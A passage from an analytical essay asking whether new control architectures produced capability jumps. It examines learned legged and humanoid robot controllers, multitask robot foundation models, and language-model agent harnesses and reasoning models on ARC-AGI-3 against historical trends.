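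This suggests that the old LSTM had some weakness that engineers could fix while keeping recurrence. A 2022 study cited by Gundlach and colleagues is consistent with this. It compared several transformer designs, including one mixed with LSTM layers, and found that extra training data improved all of them at about the same rate.

Architectures that perform similarly on ordinary text can still differ in what they are able to learn. The StateBench experiments, which showed a clear advantage for recurrent layers after direct training, also included two language models trained on general text, a transformer and a mix of transformer and recurrent layers, each with 7 billion parameters. On tasks with swaps, both did no better than guessing at any length. Yet the much smaller mixed networks had learned such swaps perfectly at training length when trained on the task itself. Among the models trained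 on general text, task difficulty, task length and model size affected the results most.

The layout of the problem also mattered. Models that were nearly perfect when the changes were presented in a familiar format could drop almost to chance when the same changes were presented as spreadsheet edits. The architecture had expanded what these models could potentially do, but training on general text had not taught them to use the added capacity.

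### The transformer's advantage in years

AI Impacts measures discontinuities in years, and one can convert the saving from transformers to years too. Suppose laboratories had kept using LSTMs and waited for larger training budgets to bring the same improvement. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that frontier budgets have grown 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, their fitted curves imply the following delays. The last two rows are for budgets far larger than those they tested.

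| Operations needed to train the LSTM | Saving from using a transformer | Equivalent growth in budgets |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | About 7 times | 1.4 years |
| 10¹⁸ | About 26 times | 2.3 years |
| 10²⁰ | About 90 times | 3.2 years |
| 10²² | About 340 times | 4.1 years |

Even the last row is well short of a moderate discontinuity, which is hard to reach when budgets grow this fast. On a small budget in the table, the transformer saved only as much computation as a year or two of budget growth would have supplied, so its arrival need not have looked like a jump. Laboratories could discover the steeper slope only by training both architectures at several sizes and seeing the gap widen.

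The savings depended on both the budgets and the architecture. The large savings came later, as budgets grew, so someone who looked only at dates might credit the faster computers alone, as one might with the robots of the 1990s.

A change in scaling slope can make a single design look like a series of inventions. Gundlach and colleagues consider transformers that share one modern design but are trained with increasing amounts of compute. The design appears to become about 63% more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but it stays twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer throughout.

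The steeper slope also matters for tasks with a pass mark, because the steadily falling loss reaches the passing level sooner. If a task required the loss that an LSTM reaches with 10²² operations, these curves suggest that a transformer would first have passed it about four years before an LSTM.

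## Robots whose controllers were replaced by learned ones

The cleanest way to compare controllers on a physical robot is to keep the body the same and change only the controller. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues came close to this in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019). They trained a neural network to move the legs of ANYmal, a four-legged robot the size of a medium dog, then compared it on the same hardware with the best controller engineers had designed by hand.

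### Training a robot to walk in simulation

Engineers usually split the control of a legged robot into modules. One module treats the robot as a single heavy point on weightless legs and calculates where the next foot should land. A second plans the foot's path through the air, and a third drives the joints along that path. These approximations hold only for a narrow range of movements, so the robot accelerates slowly and keeps its body upright. Engineers spend months tuning the modules and must retune them for each new robot or manoeuvre.

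Reinforcement learning replaces this tuning with trial and error, in which a formula scores the network's movements and a training program adjusts the network to raise the score. On a real robot this can take weeks or months, and a half-trained network may make sudden, chaotic movements. Hwangbo and colleagues therefore trained theirs in simulation:

1. They measured the robot's physical properties and estimated how far off the measurements might be.
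2. They recorded how the real joints responded to commands, and trained a separate network to predict the turning force that each command produces. ANYmal's motors act through springs, and nobody had a formula that described them accurately enough.
3. They trained the controller in a simulator that included these predictions and ran about a thousand times faster than real time.
4. They copied the trained controller onto the robot.

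The second step reduces what roboticists call the reality gap, the difference between a simulated robot and the real one. Most teams also use the other common remedy, which is to vary the simulation at random, for instance by pushing the robot or adding noise to its sensor readings, so that the controller learns to tolerate errors.

No training session took longer than eleven hours on a personal computer, or about fifteen months of practice at that speed. The finished controller is a feed-forward network that takes in a history of the robot's states and outputs a target position for each joint, using about 0.1% of the onboard computing power.

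Hwangbo and colleagues gave both controllers the same series of commands for 30 seconds, with a new speed and direction every two seconds.

| Average over the test | Hand-designed controller | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Error in speed | 0.231 m/s | 0.143 m/s |
| Error in turning rate | 0.278 rad/s | 0.174 rad/s |
| Turning force at the joints | 11.7 Nm | 8.23 Nm |
| Mechanical power | 97.3 W | 78.1 W |

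By these figures, the older controller's error in speed was 62% higher than the network's, although the paper's text gives about 95%. The older controller had to use a bouncing trot, its only gait that is stable at 1 metre per second. At lower speeds, using its most efficient gait, it needed about as much power as the network. The network also beat ANYmal's previous speed record by 25%.

All of these are improvements in things ANYmal could already do. The new behaviour was getting up after a fall. A fallen robot may be lying on any part of its body, and has to swing its limbs to flip itself over. Earlier methods work poorly here because they depend on specifying in advance which parts will touch the ground. Hwangbo and colleagues knew of no robot of similar complexity that had done this. They trained this skill separately from walking, but both ran on the same program with different network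 parameters.

The same robot body was therefore shown to do more with a new controller. The experiment doesn't show how much of this came from architecture, because the researchers switched from separate modules to a single network and from hand-tuning to reinforcement learning at the same time. Feed-forward networks were an old design, and Moravec had included neural networks in his 1991 list of overrated methods. The new elements were a fast, accurate simulator and better training algorithms.

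ANYmal's body also helped, since its springy joints withstand impacts, much like the motors that Sangbae Kim credited with making learned walking practical. But the network did not yet beat hand-designed controllers everywhere. Hwangbo and colleagues wrote that an older, modular controller on another robot still walked best over rough terrain.

### From four legs to whole humanoids

Figure, an American humanoid robot company, claims to have replaced hand-written control code with a network on a much larger scale. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a controller with three levels.

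| Level | Speed | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| System 2 | Slow | Interprets the scene and the spoken or written request, and sets the next goal |
| System 1 | 200 times a second | Turns camera images, touch and joint positions into a target for every joint |
| System 0 | 1,000 times a second | Keeps the robot balanced while moving the joints to their targets |

System 0 replaced the code, which by Figure's count ran to 109,504 lines. It learned by imitating more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement in over 200,000 parallel simulated environments. The robot scored well whenever it moved like the person in the recording, so walking, crouching and reaching did not each need a separate scoring formula. The levels are arranged more like Shakey's than Brooks's, since each level gives the one below it something to carry out.

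In Figure's main film, the robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher in a full-sized kitchen. The task takes four minutes and 61 actions, and Figure believes it is the longest and most complex that a humanoid has completed on its own. At one point the robot closes a drawer with its hip because both hands are full. The company's previous controller moved only the upper body.

The number of deleted lines is weak evidence that the robot can do more, because a network could replace all that code and do exactly what the code did. Figure would have to run the old code and the new network on the same robot to measure the gain, and its announcement reports no such test. The hardware changed too. The latest robot has palm cameras and fingertip sensors that detect a force of three grams. It uses both to pick a pill out of a medicine box, where its fingers often hide the pill from the head camera.

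The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* adds that Figure gave no error rates and did not say how many attempts the film took. The dishes were plastic, and it is unclear how well the robot would work in a different kitchen. A robot that got each action right 95% of the time, and never corrected a mistake, would complete all 61 actions about once in 23 attempts. The film therefore shows that the robot can perform these actions, but not how reliably.

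Boston Dynamics' humanoid, Atlas, has also been running on a learned model, which the company developed with Toyota Research Institute. In a film released by Toyota (2025), Atlas unpacks parts from a crate and sorts them, and continues when somebody moves the crate or partly closes it. Like Helix 02, the model determines what the hands do as well as how the robot balances, which an ANYmal-style walking network cannot do.

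### How a vision-language-action model works

Most general-purpose robot controllers now use a vision-language-action model for these decisions. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) explains how this works in π0.5, a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence.

1. The developers start with a vision-language model, a network that has already learned from huge numbers of images and texts to connect pictures with words.
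2. People steer robots by remote control through many tasks. The system records the camera images, the instruction and the robot's movements, and annotators describe each short stretch of movement in words.
3. Training adjusts the network until it predicts the recorded movements from the images and the instruction. This is called behaviour cloning. It involves no trial and error, unlike ANYmal's training.
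4. In use, the network looks at the scene, writes down the next small step in words, reads those words back in, and then outputs a short series of movements.

In symbols, the model is a probability distribution

π(a_t, …, a_{t+H} | o_t, l_t),

where o_t is what the robot senses at time t, l_t is the instruction, and the a's are the actions from that moment until H steps later. For a robot with two arms and wheels, each action consists of 16 numbers. Six give the position and orientation of each hand, one opens or closes each gripper, and two move the base.

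A network built to produce words needs a way to produce smooth movements. One method divides movements into units that the network can output like words. Another starts with random numbers and removes the randomness in several passes to leave a plausible movement. The model from Toyota Research Institute uses the second method. It predicts 16 actions a tenth of a second apart, the robot carries out the first eight, and the model then predicts again from new observations.

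These models have little memory. According to the formula above, π0.5 acts on what it senses now, and Toyota's model acts on its two most recent observations. Their architecture is therefore close to that of the reactive toy car, although their rule for turning input into action is vastly more complicated. If a robot with such a controller were told to add two spoonfuls of salt to a soup, it would have to judge from the look of the soup whether it had already added one.

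In March 2026 Physical Intelligence announced models with both short-term and long-term memory, and it says this memory makes complex tasks of more than ten minutes possible. Theory predicts that this kind of change should matter, but the claim should be tested by comparing models that differ only in memory.

### From one task to many

ANYmal needed a separately trained network for each skill, and robot arms long had the same limitation. Engineers would record hundreds or thousands of demonstrations of one task and train a controller on them, but it often failed when the object or the room changed. Google's RT-1, RT-2 and later Gemini Robotics, and Physical Intelligence's π series, instead use one network trained on many tasks. Developers have pooled their recordings to train such networks, and one shared collection, Open X-Embodiment, contains more than a million recorded attempts from 22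 kinds of robot.

The companies describe their latest models in terms much like Moravec's. In April 2026 Physical Intelligence introduced π0.7 as a "step-change in generalization". Two months earlier it had predicted that such models would bring about "a Cambrian explosion of robotics". Its competitor Generalist AI also claims "a step change in capabilities" in *GEN-1*, but concedes that the model does not solve all tasks.

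Three groups have published results that help to test such claims. All three evaluated their own models, but with very different amounts of care.

### Toyota's blind trials

The most careful test is in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2025). A large behaviour model is a network that has learned many manipulation tasks from demonstrations. To find out what the many tasks contribute, the team at Toyota Research Institute trained one network on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations and then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on a single task. They compared it with a network of the same architecture trained from scratch on that task alone. The robot and the demonstrations of that task were also the same, so the difference in performance came from the earlier training.

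The robot was a pair of arms at a table. For each test, an evaluator arranged the objects to match a picture of the starting position, then ran the controllers in random order without knowing which was which. Every controller had 50 attempts at each real task and about 200 at each simulated one. In all, the team ran 1,800 attempts on real robots and over 47,000 in simulation.

On average, the fine-tuned network did better than the one trained from scratch, both on real robots and in simulation. Its advantage was larger in unfamiliar conditions. Of 16 simulated tasks from its earlier training, it was clearly better on three under normal conditions and on ten when the researchers changed the lighting, colours and camera positions.

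The team also tried five long real-world tasks that were new to the network, such as coring and slicing an apple or installing the brake rotor of a bicycle. The fine-tuned network succeeded clearly more often than one trained from scratch on two of the tasks and got clearly further on four. The network trained from scratch never finished setting a breakfast table, while the fine-tuned one sometimes did. Extra data therefore added a task to what the robot had been shown to do, without any change in architecture.

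Earlier training also reduced the number of new demonstrations required. Across the simulated tasks, the fine-tuned network needed less than 30% of the demonstrations to match the network without earlier training. The trial data released in 2026 lists 229 demonstrations for the breakfast-table task. The fine-tuned network got further with 15% of them, about 34, than the other network did with all of them. The team estimates that, overall, fine-tuning reaches the same performance with a third to a fifth of the data.

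#### Looking for a jump

The researchers repeated the earlier training with four datasets of different sizes to see whether performance rises suddenly at some point. The smallest contained a quarter of the tasks Toyota had recorded, and the largest contained all of them plus the recordings from other laboratories. They fine-tuned each network on five new simulated tasks and measured the share of steps it completed.

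Performance rose steadily with each addition. Barreiros and colleagues "saw no evidence of performance discontinuities or sharp inflection points" at the scales they examined.

The researchers measured completed steps because these networks rarely finished the whole task, which left too few successes to compare. That was sensible, but a measure that gives partial credit is also the least likely to show a jump. The largest dataset was also small by 2026 industry standards, so a transition that happens only with a hundred times more data would not have appeared.

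#### Warnings for other studies

A success rate measured over 50 attempts has an uncertainty of 20 to 30 percentage points, according to Barreiros and colleagues. If one controller succeeds in 25 of 50 attempts and its successor in 32, the difference could be due to chance alone. Many robotics papers rely on fewer attempts, and the team warns that some may be reporting noise.

Before training, engineers rescale the recorded movements so that all the numbers fall in a similar range. Barreiros and colleagues found that details like this have a large effect on performance, often larger than changes to the architecture or training algorithm. They discovered only afterwards that an error in their code had rescaled some recordings incorrectly. In a smaller simulated check, the corrected network performed about the same in normal conditions and better in unfamiliar ones. Someone who fixed such an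 error while switching to a new architecture could wrongly credit the architecture with the improvement.

Individual networks can also fail for no obvious reason. On one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned network succeeded only 33.5% of the time, well below its rival. In 89 of 200 attempts, the robot never moved from its starting position. The team did not measure how much results vary between training runs, because this would have been too expensive. Some of their networks may therefore have done well or badly by chance, like those in the addition experiment by Zhao and colleagues.

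Finally, the network trained on many tasks was no better than the single-task networks until it was fine-tuned. One network can evidently learn many skills, but on this evidence it does not perform each of them better. The researchers suspect that their network often misidentified the task in the instruction because its language component was small.

### A "phase transition" at Generalist

Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published in November 2025, reports the kind of sudden change that Toyota did not find. The company trained models on 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation, about 160 times as much as Toyota used. A model with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving, even with more training, while models with 6 and 7 billion parameters kept improving. Generalist calls this a "phase transition" and suggests that physical skill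 requires a minimum network size.

The models were measured by their error in predicting the next movement on a task they had not seen. Prediction error is continuous, so a pass/fail threshold cannot have created the difference. But Generalist names only three model sizes, and none between 1 and 6 billion parameters. If models with 2, 3 and 4 billion parameters gave results evenly spaced between the extremes, the word "transition" would be misleading. Ordinary scaling would also make a small model stop improving while larger ones continue, because at some point a network's size limits it more than its data does. Generalist believes the effect is stronger than this, and that too much data leaves the small model unable to absorb more. The company would need to test intermediate sizes to show where this begins.

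When the company varied the amount of data instead of the size of the model, it found no transition. The error followed the same kind of curve as a language model's loss,

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α,

where D is the number of recorded movements, and D_c and α are constants that depend on the task. If α were 0.1, for example, each doubling of the data would remove about 7% of the remaining error, and no doubling would matter more than the one before. On this point Generalist and Toyota agree.

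Generalist trained models on eight sets of recordings from different suppliers and concluded that the quality and variety of data matter more than the amount. The best and worst sets differed by less than 5% in prediction error.

Generalist also tested its models on real robots, in blind comparisons like Toyota's. Models with more earlier training succeeded more often, and the best reached a 99% success rate "in certain cases" after further training on more than 550 hours of data for those tasks. Success rates reflect behavioural range more closely than prediction error does, but the company reports the phase transition only for prediction error.

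#### From GEN-0 to GEN-1

The successor, GEN-1, appeared in April 2026. The company reports that it succeeds 99% of the time on certain tasks, compared with about 64% for the previous generation, and works up to three times faster (Robotics and Automation News, 2026). The model needs about one hour of data from the robot to learn a new task.

The rise from 64% to 99% took about five months and cut failures from 36 in a hundred attempts to one. But Generalist had already reached 99% in some cases with GEN-0 and a lot of task data, so the main advance may be that robots now reach that rate with far less preparation. That would still considerably widen the range of tasks robots can do reliably, because a company can teach a robot many more tasks if each takes one hour instead of hundreds.

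The published figures are not enough to determine how much of this the architecture contributed. Generalist describes GEN-1 as a full redesign, but the company also increased the training data to half a million hours, nearly double what GEN-0 had. It could separate the two effects by training the old design on the new data. Nobody can calculate the size of a discontinuity either, because two generations are too few to establish a trend.

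### Learning from human hands

Physical Intelligence reports a different sort of jump, in the kinds of data a robot can learn from. Videos of people doing chores are much cheaper to record than demonstrations on a robot, but human hands look and move differently from grippers. Earlier attempts to train robots on such videos usually had to compensate for these differences, for example by editing a robot arm into the video.

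Kareer and colleagues did not use this trick. They filmed people with a camera on the head and, in most versions, one on each wrist. Software tracked the hands in three dimensions, and the researchers gave the results to π0.5 as if they came from one more kind of robot. They recorded only 14 hours in total. Each video showed something missing from the robot's own data, and the researchers tested whether the robot could then do it.

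| Task | What only the human videos showed | Robot data only | With human videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy a spice rack | The kitchen used in the test | 32% | 71% |
| Tidy a dresser | The room used in the test | 25% | 50% |
| Clear a table | New kinds of object | 53% | 63% |
| Pack eggs | Sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

In the egg task, the robot trained on its own data could put eggs in cartons but distributed them at random. After training on the videos, it sorted most of them correctly, although no robot demonstration had shown it how to sort. Average performance in the paper's table rose from 42% to 66%, a factor of about 1.6. The paper says the videos nearly doubled performance, which is true of the first two tasks but not of the average.

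Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025) bases its claim of emergence on a second experiment. The researchers repeated the procedure with models whose earlier robot training ranged from none to the full collection, with data from other types of robot added in the final version. The architecture, test robot and human videos stayed the same. The videos did not help models with little or no earlier training, but they helped a lot when that training was most varied. On the egg task, robots trained without the videos stopped improving after about 60% of the robot data, while those trained with them continued to improve.

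The researchers also examined the networks' internal activity for a cause of the improvement. In models with little earlier training, images of human hands and robot grippers produced quite separate patterns of activity. With more varied training, the patterns increasingly overlapped, which suggests that the networks had learned to represent hands and grippers as similar things. Most claims of emergence come with less evidence about the cause, but the overlap only accompanied the improvement and may not have caused it.

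It is less certain whether the change was sudden. According to the paper, the benefit appears only beyond a certain scale, but according to the company's summary, it increases as the robot data grow. With only six levels of training, a threshold is hard to distinguish from a curve that starts near zero and steepens. Two of the four tasks also gave no partial credit, which tends to make any rise in scores steeper. NVIDIA's *EgoScale* (2026), which used more than 20,000 hours of human video, also calls this kind of transfer "fundamentally a scaling phenomenon". That supports the importance of scale, but it doesn't show a sudden change, because transfer can improve smoothly with scale.

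If the finding holds, its main effect will come later, as robots learn new things from the large supply of demonstrations in human video. The ability to learn from that video does not itself let a robot do anything new. Barron and colleagues describe changes of this sort in animals, but they attribute them to changes in the brain's architecture, whereas here the cause was more varied experience in a network of the same design.

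The four comparisons below are the ones in which researchers could have seen a jump.

| Comparison | What the researchers varied | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota's models | Amount and variety of robot data | Share of steps completed | Steady rise |
| GEN-0, by data | Amount of robot data | Prediction error | Steady fall |
| GEN-0, by size | Number of parameters | Prediction error | Claimed transition between 1 and 6 billion |
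| π0.5 with human videos | Variety of robot data | Scores on four tasks | Videos help only after varied training |

None of them varied the architecture. The two claimed jumps come from a larger network and from more varied data, so even if both are real, they aren't evidence that a new control architecture causes jumps. The announced systems that do have a new architecture, such as Helix 02 and GEN-1, also had changes to their sensors or data.

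### Outside the laboratory

A factory or warehouse manager needs to know how long a robot works before somebody has to help it. The companies mostly report the success rate per attempt, which is easy to convert into that time if we assume a pace of work. For example, a robot that makes one attempt a minute makes 480 attempts in an eight-hour shift.

| Success rate | Failures | 
|---|---|
| 64% | About 173 per shift |
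| 99% | About 5 per shift |
| 99.99% | About 1 per month of 20 shifts |
| 99.998% | About 1 per six months |

At 99%, a robot fails about every hour and forty minutes, far short of the six months between mishaps that satisfied Moravec's buyers. The comparison is a little unfair, because a vehicle falling down the stairs is a bigger problem than an arm dropping a shirt it can pick up again. A success rate alone doesn't distinguish failures the robot can correct from those that need a person. Five failures a shift may be acceptable if the robot corrects four of them without help, or if one person can look after twenty robots.

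Laboratory tests are also too short to establish such rates. Toyota attempted each real task 50 times, and even 50 successes in a row would be compatible with one failure in 17. To show with similar confidence that a robot fails no more than once a month, a company would need nearly 29,000 attempts without a failure, or three months of shifts. It could collect that evidence only from robots in regular use.

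By late 2026 the developers were trying to get their models into such use. Generalist says its test tasks come from the clothing, manufacturing, logistics, car and electronics industries. Figure uses metal parts from its own factory in one of its demonstrations. In October, Physical Intelligence opened a trial service that lets customers train its latest models on their own data and run them over the internet on their own robots.

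The customer still has to teach the robot each job. But Generalist AI says this takes an hour of demonstrations with GEN-1, a much smaller obstacle than the programming that put off buyers of driverless vehicles in the 1990s. Generalist claims that as little as 12 seconds of demonstration can be enough for the next version, GEN-1.5. Both figures come from the company that sells the model, and customers have not yet reported how often a robot taught in 12 seconds gets the job right.

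## Language models given new ways to reason and act

Robot developers have rarely changed a controller without also changing the body, the sensors or the training data. Language models can allow a cleaner comparison, because a tester can keep the same finished model and change only the program around it, called a *harness*. The harness determines what text the model reads, which tools it can use and what information carries over from one call to the next. Developers have also changed how they train the models themselves, and since September 2024 they have released models trained to reason at length in writing before they answer.

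Harnesses and reasoning training both change the control architecture but leave the underlying transformer the same. A harness changes the system's memory and the order in which it does things. Reasoning training makes a model send its intermediate results back through the network many more times before it answers.

### How an agent loop works

A language model on its own turns one text into another and stores nothing afterwards. If a program requests a move in a game and then the next one, the model can take the first move into account only if the second request includes it. An *agent* is a model in a harness, a program that keeps making such requests until the task is finished.

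ARC-AGI-3 is a test made of puzzle games. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, gets no instructions, and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, describes a harness for these games that works roughly as follows:

1. The harness saves the current board to a file as text and adds it to a log of all earlier boards.
2. If no planned moves are waiting, the harness calls the model.
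3. The model searches the log, writes a short program to test an idea about the rules, runs it and reads the result. It can do this repeatedly.
4. The model puts one or more moves in a queue.
5. The harness plays the moves, the game returns a new board, and the loop starts again.

The network doesn't change during the game. Everything the agent learns about the rules is in the log, the notes and the programs, so an agent that loses them has to start again.

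Tools can also take over part of the control. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, describes a model playing a maze game in a harness that let it run code. The model first wrote a program to find routes. It then added one for combat, one to predict where the guards would walk, and one to check its predictions against the game. Stored-program computers could always run new control programs, but until recently a person had to write them.

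### The same model in two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, in two harnesses. The Standard harness is a minimal interface that works the same way for every company's models. In it, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features built by the model's developer. For Astra, this harness kept the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and used *compaction*, which replaces a long conversation with a shorter version. By default, ARC Prize does not give models extra tools, such as the ability to run code.

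The company lets users set how much the model reasons before each reply, and ARC Prize tested six settings.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |

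The figures that most reports quoted, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best score in each harness and come from different settings.

Extra computing cannot explain the gain, because the better runs, which used the Provider Adapter, cost about $17,000 to $23,000 each, against $26,000 to $50,000 in the Standard harness. ARC Prize found that the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens on the 167 combinations of game and reasoning effort that Astra solved in both harnesses. The model and the games were also the same, so this is closer to a controlled experiment than most comparisons of control architectures.

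The two harnesses still differ in more than one way, and the table gives only limited evidence about which difference mattered. With reasoning effort set to none, the model should have had little or no private reasoning to preserve, yet its score rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. A fuller record of the game probably accounts for most of that rise. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra without reasoning in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. This doesn't show that reasoning training is unimportant, because Astra had that training at every setting. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so low effort may have scored worse than none by chance.

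#### Why the lower score is the like-for-like one

ARC Prize uses the Standard score to compare models from different companies because all the models use the same interface. Each company's memory features are different, so a gap between two models' scores in their own adapters could come from the models or from the features. ARC Prize also thinks a machine with general intelligence should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions.

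The same interface can still suit some models better than others. OpenAI trains its models with their private reasoning kept in the conversation, according to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). A harness that discards this reasoning creates conditions the models did not encounter in training, so they may perform worse. Part of the 36-point gap at maximum effort therefore probably arose because the harness removed a memory that Astra was trained to rely on. Adding the same memory to a model trained without it might raise its score much less.

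Comparing scores across the two harnesses exaggerates the jump between models. The most widely shared comparison in September put Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model from July. TNW, which had also published the comparison, later explained that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, so the new model brought a gain of 55 points rather than 92, which is still very large for two months.

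### Do weaker models gain as much?

OpenAI had already run a similar comparison on GPT-5.6 Sol. In ARC Prize's harness, the model could see its past moves and brief notes about them, but not its earlier reasoning. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deleting old messages. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

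Together, the two comparisons give results for two models, each in two kinds of harness. Historians of robotics lack a comparable set of results. All four results are at maximum reasoning effort.

| | Minimal harness | Reasoning kept, with compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness added 25 points to Sol's score and 36 to Astra's. The score of Sol, the weaker model, nearly tripled, while Astra's rose by a factor of 1.6. But Astra gained almost all the points it had been missing, and Sol gained less than a third of its missing points. Changing the model from Sol to Astra made a bigger difference than changing the harness, adding 49 points in the first column and 60 in the second. These last two figures are rough because the models played different games, and scores depend on the games used. In the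 minimal harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games but 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which ARC Prize keeps for its own tests.

The scoring formula magnifies such differences. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that a completed level earns

(human moves / AI moves)²,

up to a maximum of 1. If a person needs 10 moves, a model that takes 40 scores 6% for the level and one that takes 20 scores 25%. An agent that forgets what it has tried will waste moves, so better memory raises the score faster than it reduces the waste. If Sol had completed exactly the same levels in both harnesses, using 41% fewer moves would have been enough to triple its score. In fact it completed more levels as well. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard, and with the new harness Sol solved all six.

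Much weaker models seem to gain little. In May 2026 ARC Prize adapted OpenClaw, an existing agent harness with memory and the ability to run code, to the public games. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, it scored 5.2%, while models without such help were scoring below 1%. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 100% for GPT-6.2 and between 97% and 100% for the best new models from Google and Anthropic, but only 2.8% for Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5. The list doesn't show which harness produced each score, although its figure for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter result. If Haiku also had its developer's memory features, they helped it very little.

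One explanation is that memory helps a model only if the model can work out something worth remembering. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has understood a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It calls this a "more binary-like pattern" and had expected that models able to solve the games would still need many more moves than people. In the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. A harness could therefore greatly raise the score of a model that needs only a little help to understand a game, but do almost nothing for a model that is further from understanding it.

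### Harnesses that contain part of the answer

A harness can also raise a score because the person who wrote it has solved part of the problem. Researchers at Duke University worked with ARC Prize on a hand-crafted harness for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026. The Decoder reports that the model scored 97.1% on a game the harness was built for and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The harness resembles a new controller more than a new architecture, because it enabled one behaviour without otherwise widening the model's range.

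ARC Prize put as much human understanding of the games as it could into its own *Human Intelligence Harness*, which scored 95.3% on the public set in April 2026. The best model in the minimal harness had scored 0.37% the month before. A reader who saw only those two numbers might wrongly think that models had learned to play the games within weeks.

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, distinguishes harnesses made for the test from general settings available to every customer. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepts general settings, including OpenAI's two, if testers report the settings and the cost. He concedes that this creates "a potential parity issue" between companies.

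Some harnesses are hard to place on either side of that line. Strands Agents claims that its loop, with general tools for searching files and running programs, took Claude Opus 5 to 99.95%, and that a harness from NVIDIA took the same model to 100%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.2% for the model without either harness. If general tools made that difference, the effect of the harness was even larger than for Astra. But Strands Agents is reporting on its own product, and outside developers can normally test only on the public games. A developer who has watched a model fail on those games can adjust many small details of the harness until the model succeeds. The company has published its code, so other people could run it on games written afterwards.

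### How far reasoning models were ahead of the trend

Reasoning training usually uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions. The model attempts each problem many times, writing out its reasoning. The program checks the final answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts the network so that the reasoning behind correct answers becomes more likely. After many rounds, models tend to write longer chains of reasoning, check their work and try another approach when one fails.

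Transformers could already write out intermediate steps, so the training improved how they used this existing loop rather than giving them a new one.

OpenAI released the first of these models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024 and the full o1 in December. The research group Epoch AI combines results from nearly 40 tests into a single score for each model, called the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the last leading model before the reasoning models, scored 130.0 in June 2024, a rise of 3.3 points a year. Epoch AI puts o1 at 142.7.

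The years-ahead calculation that follows is not Epoch AI's own. It puts these scores into AI Impacts' formula:

(142.7 − 130.0) / 3.3 − 0.5 ≈ 3.3 years.

The extra points arrived in six months, when they would have taken nearly four years at the earlier rate. This is a clear acceleration, but it is well short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate discontinuity. To reach that threshold, o1 would have needed a score of about 165. Epoch AI's 90% range for o1 is 140.9 to 143.7, or between 2.8 and 3.7 years ahead of the earlier trend.

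The choice of trend matters more than the uncertainty in o1's score. A trend based on only two models is weak, and this one starts at GPT-4, which may itself have been a large advance. Epoch AI's longer series shows a faster earlier rate of progress.

| Rate used for comparison | Points a year | Lead of o1 |
|---|---|---|
| From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3 | 3.3 years |
| Models without reasoning training | 6 | 1.6 years |
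| Best models before April 2024 | 8 | 1.1 years |

Part of the advance had also come three months earlier, when o1-mini scored 136.6.

On a single test, the same change can look like a historic jump. Scores on ARC-AGI-1, an older set of puzzles from Chollet, took four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. In December 2024 OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, scored 75.7%. Chollet, quoted by Willison (2024), called this a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities". At the earlier rate of 1.25 points a year, scores would have reached that level about 56 years later. That gap is so large largely because the earlier trend, based on two scores near zero, was so slow. OpenAI had also trained o3 on the test's public training puzzles.

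AI Impacts' formula has the opposite bias on ARC-AGI-3, where the best verified score rose very fast, from 0.37% in March 2026 to 30.2% in July. At that rate, the 37-point gap between Astra's best results in the two harnesses equals about five months of progress.

#### When progress sped up, and why

Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. It also found that the length of task that models can complete half the time began growing 40% faster in October 2024. In Grace's terms, this is a change of rate. The change lasted, and after the first reasoning models appeared, the index kept rising by 14 points a year.

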